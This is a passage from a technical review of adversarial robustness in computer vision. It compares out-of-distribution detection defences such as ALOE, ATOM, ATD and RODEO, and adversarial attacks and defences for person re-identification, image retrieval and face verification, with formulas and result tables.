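ALOE, the method that *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* introduced, attacks both groups of images during training. With $K$ known classes and $p_k(x)$ as the probability of class $k$, its objective is

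$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on known images. The second term applies to the outliers, which have no label, so it uses a uniform target that gives every known class a probability of $1/K$. The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from uniform, and training moves the prediction back toward uniform.

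Suppose the animal classifier gives an attacked photograph of a pizza a probability of 0.9 for "horse" and 0.02 for each of the other five animals. The second term is then about 3.3. It reaches its minimum of about 1.8 when every animal has a probability of one sixth. At that point the maximum softmax probability is as low as it can be, so the system can easily reject the pizza.

The original tests drew training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, and perturbed both known and outside test images by only 1/255. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone had an AUROC of 66.7% under attack. Adding unaltered outliers to the training raised it to 78.4%, and attacking those outliers as well, as ALOE does, raised it to 91.3%. At the threshold that keeps 95% of known images, ALOE still accepted 54% of attacked outside images.

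The benefit of attacking the outliers during training nearly disappears with larger perturbations. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and tested ALOE with perturbations of 8/255, attacking both known and unknown inputs in the test. With softmax scores, ALOE had an AUROC of 28.7%, compared with 28.5% for the version trained on unaltered outliers and 17.4% for adversarial training without outliers.

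Two of the eight test datasets, both of scenes, account for much of ALOE's gain. ALOE scores 50% to 52% on those two and at most 23% on each of the other six. Its average over those six is 21.3%, almost exactly what adversarial training with OpenMax achieves on them without training on outliers.

### ATOM: protect only the outliers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, leave the known images unaltered and attack only the outliers. (The same five researchers developed ALOE.) They give the classifier an extra class, $K+1$, for everything outside the known classes, and minimise

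$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} -\log p_{K+1}(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The system rejects an image when $p_{K+1}$ is high. In practice, ATOM attacks half of each batch of outliers and leaves the other half clean.

ATOM also selects its outliers, because most random photographs are too easy to teach the network much. Before each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, it scores 400,000 candidates with the current network and sorts them by how familiar they look. It skips the 50,000 most familiar and trains on the next 100,000. Skipping the most familiar may be sensible because some of them could show known classes.

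Chen and colleagues attacked only unknown images when they tested ATOM, and reported an AUROC of 88.9% on CIFAR-10. At the threshold that keeps 95% of known images, ATOM accepted 21% of the attacked images. It would have accepted about 45% if its training outliers had been chosen at random, and nearly all of them if it had been trained without attacks. ACET, an earlier method that attacks outliers without selecting them, had an AUROC of 78.1% in Chen and colleagues' test. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) groups ATOM and ACET with FROB, a few-shot method that both selects and attacks outliers.

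ATOM never trains on attacked versions of known images, so an attacker can still make those images look unknown. In a retest by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, ATOM's AUROC fell from 98.3% to 15.6% when the attack altered only known images.

### ATD: reuse robust features and learn a new rule

Azizmalayeri and colleagues developed ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, to protect both groups. It has three parts:

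1. A feature extractor turns each image into a feature. This is a network trained with HAT on the known classes, without its final classification layer.
2. A generator turns random numbers into artificial features, and learns to make them pass for features of known images.
3. A discriminator $D$ receives a feature and outputs a number near 1 for "known" and near 0 for "outside". This number is the familiarity score.

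The discriminator trains on attacked known images, attacked real outliers and the generator's features. Write $\phi$ for the extractor and $G(z)$ for the generator's output from random numbers $z$. The objective is

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\Big[\log \min_{\delta} D(\phi(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_\delta D(\phi(x+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big].$$

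The attack lowers the discriminator's output for a known image and raises it for an outlier, as a rejection attack would. The generated features need no attack, because the generator is already trained to make them deceptive. The real outliers are photographs of food, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives them the same weight as the generated features.

The table gives AUROC in per cent at 8/255, with unseen images from eight other datasets.

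| Known classes | Method | No attack | Known attacked | Unseen attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE, softmax | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE, softmax | 70.1 | 43.8 | 31.7 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 92.5 | 8.9 | 72.8 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 87.7 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

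On CIFAR-100, ATOM protects unseen images almost as well as ATD but leaves known images vulnerable. A two-dimensional toy experiment by Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggests why. Training on attacked outliers moves the boundary closer to the known images, which protects the outliers but makes the known images easier to attack. Attacking known images during training moves the boundary outwards again. There is therefore a trade-off between the two kinds of protection, and $\alpha$ partly controls the balance.

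ATD's figures hold up under stronger tests. AutoAttack lowers them by less than one percentage point. Attacks transferred from seven other networks leave AUROC at 86.5% or higher. These attacks do less damage than direct ones, which is consistent with the defence not just hiding its gradients.

ATD's labels can still be stable under attack when its rejections are not, and vice versa, but the difference is smaller than in the Open-Set Defense Network. A label attack on known images leaves ATD with 62.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 91.8%, while a rejection attack leaves it with 84.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 83.7%.

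### Do the robust features do the work?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed parts of ATD to see which ones matter. In the versions without a feature extractor, the discriminator works directly on images, and the generator produces images instead of features.

| Feature extractor | Discriminator trained on attacked images | No attack | Known attacked | Unseen attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
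| standard | yes | 70.6 | 26.3 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| HAT | no | 94.7 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 51.1 |
| none | yes | 92.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 56.0 |
| HAT | yes | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The 2.9% in the top row is the result when only the extractor lacks robust training. The discriminator still trained on attacked known images and attacked outliers, exactly as in the full method. Examples of the unknown therefore couldn't protect a rejection rule built on features that an attacker can easily shift.

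The opposite combination, the HAT extractor with a discriminator that never saw an attacked image, works much better, with an AUROC of 51.1%. HAT's own network reaches at most 41.5%, whether it rejects images by softmax, OpenMax or distance to class means. Training a discriminator on unaltered outliers therefore adds about 10 percentage points, and attacking the training images adds another 18.

This is fairly good evidence that robust features learned from known classes can be reused even where the original rule for rejecting images fails. The features must keep some stable information about whether an image is familiar, and softmax and OpenMax use that information poorly.

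However, the ablation doesn't show that these features are necessary. A discriminator with no extractor reaches 56.0%, so adversarial training with outliers can produce useful robustness from scratch. Attacking the generated images as well lowers this to 54.6%. The standard extractor also does badly on unaltered images, with an AUROC of 70.6%. The discriminator may have learned little because attacks distorted the features during training, so the 2.9% probably reflects a poorly trained discriminator as well as unstable features.

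All these results also use unknown examples from other datasets. They show that the features help to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of flowers or scenes, which is easier than separating dogs from cats when cats are the unseen class.

### Unseen classes that resemble the known ones

ATD's advantage over HAT depends heavily on where the unseen images come from. The table gives AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10 with both groups attacked. HAT uses OpenMax.

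| Unseen images | HAT | ATD |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 44.1 | 93.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 45.2 | 90.2 |
| LSUN scenes | 45.8 | 69.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 40.6 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 38.0 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues report the CIFAR-100 result separately and leave it out of their averages. Because CIFAR-100 photographs are so similar in style to the known CIFAR-10 ones, this comparison is the closest in their paper to open-set recognition. ATD leads by only about one percentage point. When CIFAR-100 is known and CIFAR-10 is unseen instead, ATD scores 13.8% and the best version of HAT scores 10.8%.

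ATD may have learned mainly to recognise photographs from outside its own dataset. Its real outliers were pictures of food from a different collection, so the discriminator could often separate them from known images by style alone. This can't be the whole explanation, since ATD still has an AUROC of 82.0% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. But its protection against attacks seems to depend on such differences in style.

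Mirzaei and colleagues included these methods in their tests on held-out classes, in which the attack altered both groups. The table gives AUROC in per cent and includes their own method, RODEO.

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 79.5 | 37.3 | 52.4 | 25.6 | 49.8 | 18.2 |
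| ATOM | 74.8 | 4.1 | 68.3 | 5.0 | 51.4 | 2.6 |
| ATD | 68.7 | 56.5 | 49.0 | 32.4 | 50.5 | 36.1 |
| RODEO | 97.2 | 85.0 | 79.6 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 35.3 |

On CIFAR-10, ATD does better than adversarial training without outliers when both groups are attacked (32.4% against 20.6%). But on unaltered images it does no better than chance, while adversarial training has an AUROC of 65.2%. ATD also beats RODEO on attacked CIFAR-100 images, but its 36.1% is below the 50% expected by chance.

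Because the two papers share authors, a simple misunderstanding of ATD is an unlikely explanation for these results.

### Which outliers help?

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that outliers should be varied and close to the known images. Their mathematical example places known images around 0 on a line, with a standard deviation of 1, and unseen ones around 3. If the training outliers are also around 3, the best boundary is halfway, at 1.5. An attacker who can shift an image by 0.5 then causes errors on 16% of each group. If the training outliers are around 8, the boundary moves to 4, and the attacker gets 93% of the unseen images accepted. (These positions are invented, but the error rates follow from the formula in the paper.)

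This explains why a distant set of outliers can produce a bad threshold. It doesn't explain a fall in AUROC, because moving the boundary along the line doesn't change the order of the images. A lack of variety among the outliers explains that fall better. If all the training outliers lie to the right of the known images and the unseen class lies to the left, the system ranks the unseen images as the most familiar. Training on outliers in every direction prevents this.

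The choice of training outliers had a large effect on AUROC in the experiments. In one set of experiments, a single CIFAR-10 class was known and the other nine were unseen. AUROC under attack was 15.2% with Gaussian noise as the outliers and 69.3% with ImageNet photographs. A network can recognise noise by its texture without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

RODEO creates its outliers from the known images themselves:

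1. Take the name of a known class and find words with similar meanings, such as "nail" for "screw". Discard words too close to the known classes, and add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a real image of the known class, but not enough to erase it.
3. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, while a version of CLIP steers the result towards one of the new descriptions.
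4. Discard the result if CLIP still matches it to the known class.
5. Use adversarial training on the known images and the generated outliers, with the outliers in an extra class. The output for this class decides whether to reject an image.

The gains on held-out classes are substantial. RODEO's AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 is 62.7%, only about seven percentage points below its 69.5% on whole other datasets. ATD falls from 69.1% to 32.4% in the same comparison. (The caption for the results on other datasets describes the unseen images as CIFAR-100 alone, but the text describes an average over several datasets. ATD's figure fits the average and not the 38.0% that it had on CIFAR-100.)

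### Has the unknown become training data?

If the training outliers include trucks, then trucks are no longer an unseen class, even if nobody labelled them "truck". Good results on trucks would show that the network can recognise an outside class it saw in training.

RODEO may train on images of the classes held out as unknown, which is a serious problem for interpreting its results. Random splits of CIFAR-10 often hold out a class that resembles a known one, such as cats when dogs are known. RODEO looks for words close to the known classes, so "dog" could well lead it to generate cats. Its two filters wouldn't remove the cats, because they compare the new words and images with the known classes and not with the held-out ones.

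ImageNet outliers raise the same concern. ImageNet contains dogs, ships and trucks, so the outliers probably included some of the unseen classes. In the test with a single known class, ImageNet outliers gave an AUROC of 69.3% under attack, compared with 70.2% for RODEO's generated outliers. Generated outliers help much more when the known images look very different from ordinary photographs. On head scans, the AUROC under attack was 68.6% with RODEO and 1.3% with ImageNet outliers.

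The objection is weaker against ATD. Training on food improved its performance on digits and flowers, which are clearly different, so some protection extended beyond the outliers it had seen. But it didn't extend far to similar classes.

A developer who can list the likely unknowns can reasonably train on examples of them. A system that recognises five skin conditions should probably train on examples of a sixth if they are available. But an attacker who chooses which image to submit can look for a class that the developer didn't anticipate, and RODEO's results provide little evidence of how well the defence would work against such a class.

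*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduces AROS, which creates artificial outliers in the feature space and so doesn't need to choose outside classes or sample images from them. AROS pulls features towards stable equilibrium points, some for known images and some for outside ones. Features near these points tend to return after a small disturbance, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. An additional layer keeps the two kinds of equilibrium point apart.

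If a perturbation leaves a feature in the same bowl, the feature returns to the same equilibrium and the decision doesn't change. But rejecting unseen classes depends on the artificial outliers resembling those classes' real features. If an unaltered truck's feature starts in a bowl that belongs to the known classes, it will move towards a known equilibrium and the system will accept it.

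## Does robustness reach unseen identities in retrieval and face or person matching?

Robustness partly extends to people and classes absent from training. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, trained a person-matching network against attacks on the labels of its training identities, then attacked photographs of other people. The network found the right person for 48% of the attacked photographs, while an undefended network finds almost nobody. Training against attacks on the distances between features raised this to 52%, with larger gains against some other attacks. Accuracy under attack is far lower when the cameras are new as well as the people.

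### Matching people the network has never seen

Person re-identification means finding a person seen by one camera in images from other cameras. Market-1501, a standard dataset for this, has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras on a university campus. The usual split uses 751 people for training and the other 750 for testing.

During training, the network has a classification layer with one output for each of the 751 training identities. None of these outputs is correct for a new person, so the developer discards this layer after training and keeps the rest of the network, which computes the feature $\phi(x)$. At test time, the system compares the feature of a query photograph with that of every photograph in a gallery and ranks the gallery photographs by similarity or distance.

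Recall@1, often called Rank-1 in re-identification papers, is the share of queries whose top-ranked image shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also counts the other true matches. At the position of each true match, it takes the share of images so far that are correct, then averages these shares. A query with true matches in positions 1 and 4 gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

### Attacks on labels and attacks on features

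An attacker who alters a query wants its true matches to fall in the ranking. A label attack achieves this only indirectly. The person in the query has no correct label among the training identities, so the attack takes the identity $m$ with the highest logit, $w_m \cdot \phi(x) + b_m$, and tries to lower that logit. As Zheng and colleagues point out, this pushes the feature away from the weight vector $w_m$, which belongs to somebody else. (With softmax, the gradient also includes the weights of the other training identities, but none of them is the person in the query either.)

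Their alternative, the opposite-direction feature attack, doesn't use labels or the gallery. It changes the query $x$ into $x'$ by minimising

$$J(x') = \left\lVert \frac{\phi(x')}{\lVert \phi(x') \rVert} + \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert} \right\rVert^2 = 2 + 2\cos\big(\phi(x'), \phi(x)\big).$$

The right-hand side shows that this is the same as lowering the cosine similarity between the altered feature and the original one. If the altered feature pointed in the opposite direction, its similarity to every gallery entry would change sign. A true match at 0.8 would drop to −0.8, while a stranger at 0.1 would drop only to −0.1 and rank higher. The main experiments can't reach this extreme because the pooled features of a standard ResNet-50 have no negative entries, so their similarity can't fall below zero. But the attack can succeed well short of a full reversal.

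Zheng and colleagues explain the attack's strength by its first step, which in their derivation points directly opposite to the original feature. This explanation is incomplete, because such a step would shorten the feature without changing its direction, and cosine similarity ignores length. Their derivation treats the feature's length as fixed. When the length can vary, the gradient is zero at the start, where the similarity is at its maximum, so the attack needs a small initial deviation before the gradient gives it a useful direction.

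The table gives results on undefended networks, in per cent. CUB-200-2011 contains bird photographs, with 100 species for training and 100 others for testing. The measure is Recall@1 for both retrieval datasets and classification accuracy for CIFAR-10, the closed-set comparison. The basic iterative method lowers the highest logit in small steps, and the least-likely-class method raises the lowest one.

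| Attack | Market-1501, 4/255 | Market-1501, 8/255 | CUB, 4/255 | CUB, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 88.6 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| FGSM | 67.0 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 20.9 | 23.9 | 20.2 |
| Basic iterative | 61.2 | 28.1 | 26.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Least-likely class | 69.6 | 29.9 | 34.4 | 18.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Opposite direction | 53.6 | 11.0 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 27.6 | 1.8 |

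With perturbations of 8/255, the feature attack does the most damage on both retrieval datasets, but on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 it does the least. We would expect this pattern if label attacks weaken because the query belongs to none of the training classes. At 2/255, however, the feature attack has no advantage on Market-1501 either.

Label attacks still harm retrieval a lot, because any large change to the logits also changes the feature, but the amount of harm depends on the network. Zheng and colleagues also attacked a stronger re-identification model, which had a Recall@1 of 92.7% on unaltered queries. At 16/255, the two iterative label attacks reduced this to about 73%, and the feature attack reduced it to 34.0%. A developer who tried only the iterative label attacks would have thought this undefended model fairly robust. One-step FGSM would have shown the weakness more clearly, as it reduced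 Recall@1 to 37.1%.

The same gap could affect a defence, because a network trained only against label attacks hasn't been trained against the attack that does the most damage in retrieval. But the defence may still work, since features that resist one attack may also resist another.

### Training against attacks on distances

Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, give another reason why label attacks can miss their target. Two photographs of the same person may both cross into the region of another training identity while staying close to each other. Their metric attack therefore replaces the classification loss in FGSM and its iterative versions with the distance between two images, such as

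$$d(p, x) = \lVert \phi(p) - \phi(x) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $p$ is the query and $x$ is a gallery image that the attacker alters. Raising $d$ hides a person from a search, and lowering it makes one person look like another. In one example, the attack lowered the similarity between a query and its true match from 0.829 to 0.105 and raised the query's similarity to a stranger from 0.120 to 0.803.

Bai and colleagues also use the attack for defence. They train a network normally, attack its training images, and train a new network on the original and altered images together. They report that the new network does almost as well as the old one on a clean gallery and much better on an attacked gallery.

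However, the altered training images are attacks on the old network, so the new one never trains against attacks on itself. Zhou and colleagues cite results from an earlier paper in which an attacker who uses the new network's own gradients reduces its Recall@1 on Market-1501 from 91.0% to 0.4%, compared with 0.2% for the undefended network. Two defences that don't use labels, reducing the images' colour depth and smoothing them, together leave Recall@1 at 2.1%.

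Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020) instead generate new attacks throughout training. They introduced two attacks on features. The self-metric attack moves an image's feature away from its original position and needs no labels. The furthest-negative attack moves it away from other images of the same person and towards the most distant other person, by maximising

$$\sum_{x^+} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x^+) \rVert - \sum_{x^-} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x^-) \rVert ,$$

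where $x^+$ runs over images of the same person and $x^-$ over images of the distant one. Zhou and colleagues' version of this defence trains the network on the attacked images with cross-entropy and a triplet loss. A triplet consists of an anchor image $a$, a positive $p$ of the same person and a negative $n$ of somebody else. Writing $d$ for the distance between features, the triplet loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big).$$

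The triplet loss is zero when the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin $m$. Identity labels determine which images form a triplet, but the loss compares distances, as the system does at test time.

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) perturbs one member of a pair or triplet, then trains on the altered set. It also describes an attack that can be generated without labels, by moving an image's feature as far as possible from the original.

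Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, use the triplet loss to improve an ordinary classifier. The anchor is an attacked image, the positive is a clean image of the same class, and the negative is the nearest image of another class in the batch. They still generate the attack from the classification loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with 20 random starts rose from 45.2% with ordinary adversarial training to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.2%. Arranging features better can therefore make classification more robust, but the experiments tested only classes seen in training.

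### The two kinds of training on the same unseen people

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained one ResNet-50 against PGD attacks on identity labels and another against the furthest-negative attack, then tested both on people absent from training. Besides Market-1501, they used DukeMTMC, which has 702 identities for training and 702 others for testing. The attacks altered the queries in 16 steps, using the gradients of the network under test.

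The table gives Recall@1 in per cent, with mAP in brackets. The column headings show what the training attack targeted, and "iterative distance" is the iterative form of Bai and colleagues' metric attack.

| Test attack | Market-1501, labels | Market-1501, distances | Duke, labels | Duke, distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 (64.2) | 88.0 (67.2) | 73.7 (53.6) | 74.6 (54.5) |
| Furthest-negative, 8/255 | 47.9 (26.2) | 52.3 (28.4) | 38.6 (22.3) | 39.3 (23.8) |
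| Self-metric, 8/255 | 58.2 (36.3) | 68.7 (45.4) | 50.7 (33.4) | 58.0 (40.4) |
| Iterative distance, 8/255 | 50.4 (27.9) | 58.5 (34.0) | 44.0 (26.5) | 44.2 (27.0) |
| Furthest-negative, 10/255 | 38.4 (19.3) | 43.0 (22.0) | 29.6 (16.7) | 31.0 (17.4) |
| Self-metric, 10/255 | 50.5 (30.7) | 63.2 (40.6) | 45.5 (29.2) | 52.4 (36.0) |
| Iterative distance, 10/255 | 41.6 (21.3) | 52.2 (28.6) | 35.6 (21.3) | 36.6 (21.6) |

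An undefended network has a Recall@1 of 2% or less under all of these attacks. The network trained against label attacks does far better, although its training used neither the test identities nor attacks on distances. This is strong evidence that a defence can protect identities that had no label in training, evidently because the features became more stable for new people too.

Training against attacks on distances is better in every row. On Market-1501 it adds between 4 and 13 points of Recall@1 under attack. On Duke it adds about 7 points against the self-metric attack and less than 1.5 against the other two. Zhou and colleagues report the best of three runs and no spread, so the small differences on Duke could be noise. The large gains against the self-metric attack are more convincing, especially since neither network was trained on that attack.

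However, Zhou and colleagues report training all their models with cross-entropy and triplet loss, so both networks learned to arrange features by distance, and the label-trained one isn't a purely closed-set defence. The comparison therefore isolates the choice of training attack. A network trained with only a classification loss might do worse on new people.

Other training choices matter at least as much as the training attack. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 images lowered the distance-trained network's Recall@1 under the furthest-negative attack at 8/255 from 55.9% to 44.6%. That 11-point drop is larger than the 4-point difference between the two training attacks in the same test.

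### Does discarding the classifier discard robustness?

Zhou and colleagues argue that label-based training leaves part of the robustness in the classification layer, which retrieval doesn't use. To test this, they adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze the features, and retrained the last layer on clean images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 54.0% to 50.8% for a ResNet-18 and from 53.1% to 50.2% for a ResNet-50.

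The paper calls the decrease significant, but about 94% of the accuracy under attack remained, so most of the robustness in this experiment was in the features. The test only approximates retrieval, because it replaces the last layer with another one and uses known classes.

Their own defence builds on distance-based training. A diffusion model generates extra photographs of people who have few. The perturbations vary in size, from 0.3 to 1.05 times the original attack, and the training label shifts slightly towards the most distant identity. A discriminator learns to distinguish clean features from attacked ones, while the network learns to make them indistinguishable. A meta-learning step, meant to improve performance on new identities, updates the network on part of each batch and checks whether the update also helps on the rest.

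Under the furthest-negative attack at 8/255, the full method reaches a Recall@1 of 55.2% on Market-1501 and 43.5% on Duke, about 3 and 4 points above plain distance-based training. The meta-learning step alone adds 0.6 points on Market-1501 and 3.8 on Duke. But on Duke each addition alone gives between 2.8 and 3.8 points, and all of them together give only 4.2. Their effects may overlap, or the plain version may have scored low by chance in its runs.

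The gain looks much larger against published results. Zhou and colleagues list Bouniot and colleagues' defence at 18.1% on Market-1501 and DAS, a 2024 method that varies the strength of the training attack, at 24.9%, taking both figures from the DAS paper. Zhou and colleagues' plain version, which also trains against Bouniot and colleagues' attack, reaches 52.3%. Most of the 37-point improvement over Bouniot and colleagues' defence therefore comes from differences in the basic training, not from the additions.

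### New people and new cameras

In these tests, the same cameras recorded the new people and the training identities. Zhou and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which changes the people, the cameras and the location. The table gives Recall@1 for plain distance-based training under the furthest-negative attack at 8/255.

| Training data | Test data | No attack | Attacked | Share kept |
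|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 88.0 | 52.3 | 59% |
| Duke | Market-1501 | 45.3 | 17.7 | 39% |
| Duke | Duke | 74.6 | 39.3 | 53% |
| Market-1501 | Duke | 29.4 | 10.9 | 37% |

Much of the fall happens even without an attack, because matching works badly in a new location. But the attack also removes a larger share of the remaining performance. A good result on new identities from familiar cameras is therefore a poor guide to how well a defence would work at a new site. The full method improves the results under attack to 21.9% on Market-1501 and 12.9% on Duke.

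Attackers do much less damage to a defended network when they have no access to it. When Zhou and colleagues generated the altered queries on other, undefended networks, the distance-trained ResNet-50 kept a Recall@1 of 83% to 86% on Market-1501. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues reduced an undefended DenseNet's Recall@1 from 90.0% to 10.2% with queries altered on a ResNet-50, although their perturbations were twice as large.

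Distance-based training lowers accuracy on clean images by an amount that varies between datasets. On Market-1501, Recall@1 falls slightly, from 92.0% to 88.0%. On the larger MSMT17 dataset, it falls from 76.6% to 42.8%, so the defended network's top match is wrong for more than half of the clean queries.

### Feature collapse

Training on attacked triplets can cause feature collapse, in which the network gives every image nearly the same feature, making retrieval impossible. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't have this problem. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, found that collapse may occur if the attack makes the triplets too hard.

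Collapse, where the network gives every image the same feature, lowers the triplet loss whenever attacks push the average loss above the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and a strong attack moves the features so that the positive is 1.0 from the anchor and the negative only 0.7. The loss is 1.0 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the network collapses, both distances are zero and the loss is 0.2, whatever the attacker does.

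Zhou and Patel avoid collapse by stopping the attack early. They define the hardness of a triplet as

$$H = d(a,p) - d(a,n),$$

and perturb all three images only until $H$ reaches a chosen target. With their settings, the target is minus the previous step's loss, but never below −0.2. Early in training, when the loss is high, the attack stops at −0.2, where the triplet has just satisfied the margin. As the loss falls, the target rises towards zero and the attacks get stronger.

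The target never goes above zero, so an attack that stops when it reaches the target can't push the loss above 0.2, the loss of a collapsed network. The paper's experiments on bird photographs fit this account. Recall@1 on clean images was 36.8% with a constant target of −0.1, but only 0.8% with a constant target of 0, where the loss under attack equals that of a collapsed network.

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, decide when to stop the attack using a different measure, which gives more weight to the images nearest the anchor. They argue that these images show an approaching collapse earlier than the plain average does. Their method, CA-TRIDE, also alternates between attacking only the anchor and attacking only the positive and negative, which moves each altered feature further. Adding the stopping rule to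 the alternating attack raised Recall@1 from 0.8% to 34.9%.

### Results on unseen birds, cars and products

Both papers use CUB-200-2011, Cars-196 (car models) and Stanford Online Products, and follow the standard retrieval protocol, which keeps test classes out of training. The table gives Recall@1 in per cent. The attack uses perturbations of up to 8/255 to move a query's feature as far as possible from its original position. EST is an early defence that trains on images altered in the same way, and ACT trains on attacks that pull positives and negatives together.

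| Defence | Birds, clean | Birds, attacked | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked | Products, clean | Products, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 0.0 |
| EST | 37.1 | 3.9 | 57.1 | 0.7 | 52.7 | 3.8 |
| ACT | 30.6 | 13.6 | 46.8 | 18.4 | 45.3 | 15.4 |
| Zhou and Patel | 37.2 | 17.1 | 61.7 | 31.2 | 48.3 | 38.6 |
| CA-TRIDE | 34.9 | 21.6 | 60.7 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 43.2 |

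(CA-TRIDE used 16 attack steps in training and the other defences used 8. With 32 steps, Zhou and Patel's results under attack change by about a point.)

The later defences perform better than ACT on both clean and attacked images, so their robustness doesn't come only from giving up more accuracy. However, CA-TRIDE isn't the strongest against every attack. When the attack pulls a query towards its nearest wrong match, CA-TRIDE's Recall@1 on cars is 36.9%, compared with 46.0% for Zhou and Patel's method.

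Tian and colleagues also report the distances between features, which help to explain why robustness varies between datasets. For CA-TRIDE on birds, the average distance is 0.226 between images of the same class and 0.287 between images of different classes, a gap of 0.061. The attack moves a query's feature by 0.16, more than twice the gap, and the network keeps 62% of its clean Recall@1. On products, the gap is 0.226, the attack moves features by 0.14, and the network keeps 89%. As with the stability bound for familiarity scores, limiting how far features move protects a decision only if the movement is small compared with the distances between classes.

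The features of birds are also packed into a small region, so the feature space has shrunk, though it has not collapsed completely. This affects another attack in the standard test suite, which tries to raise the cosine similarity between two arbitrary images. Under this attack, the similarity on birds is 0.97 for CA-TRIDE, worse than 0.88 for the undefended network. Tian and colleagues dismiss the result because the attack uses cosine similarity while the network learned Euclidean distances.

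That objection isn't convincing if all features have length 1, as the stated range of the hardness score implies. Then $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$, so the two measures give the same ranking. A better objection is that the figure is already high without an attack. An average distance of 0.287 between different classes corresponds to a similarity of about 0.96, so the attack can have added very little. The same calculation gives 0.95 for cars and 0.78 for products, close to the 0.96 and 0.80 under attack. The score therefore mostly measures how tightly packed the network's features are.

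### From ranking to face verification

Face verification determines whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their similarity with a threshold. Bai and colleagues suggest that their metric attack could apply to it. An attacker could lower the similarity between two photographs of the same person to avoid recognition, or raise the similarity between photographs of different people to impersonate someone.

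The defence results for pedestrians, birds, cars and products don't measure whether a system correctly accepts or rejects a match. Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.9 with its true match and 0.3 with everyone else, and the system accepts matches above 0.6. If an attack lowers the similarity with the true match to 0.5, that match still ranks first and Recall@1 doesn't change, but the system no longer recognises the person.

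Recall@1 doesn't measure whether a stranger can impersonate an enrolled person, because it only covers queries that have a true match in the gallery. If a false familiarity attack raises the stranger's highest similarity from 0.3 to 0.65, the system accepts them. A defence for face matching therefore needs to be tested at a fixed threshold, with attacks on both same-person and different-person pairs, using only people absent from training.
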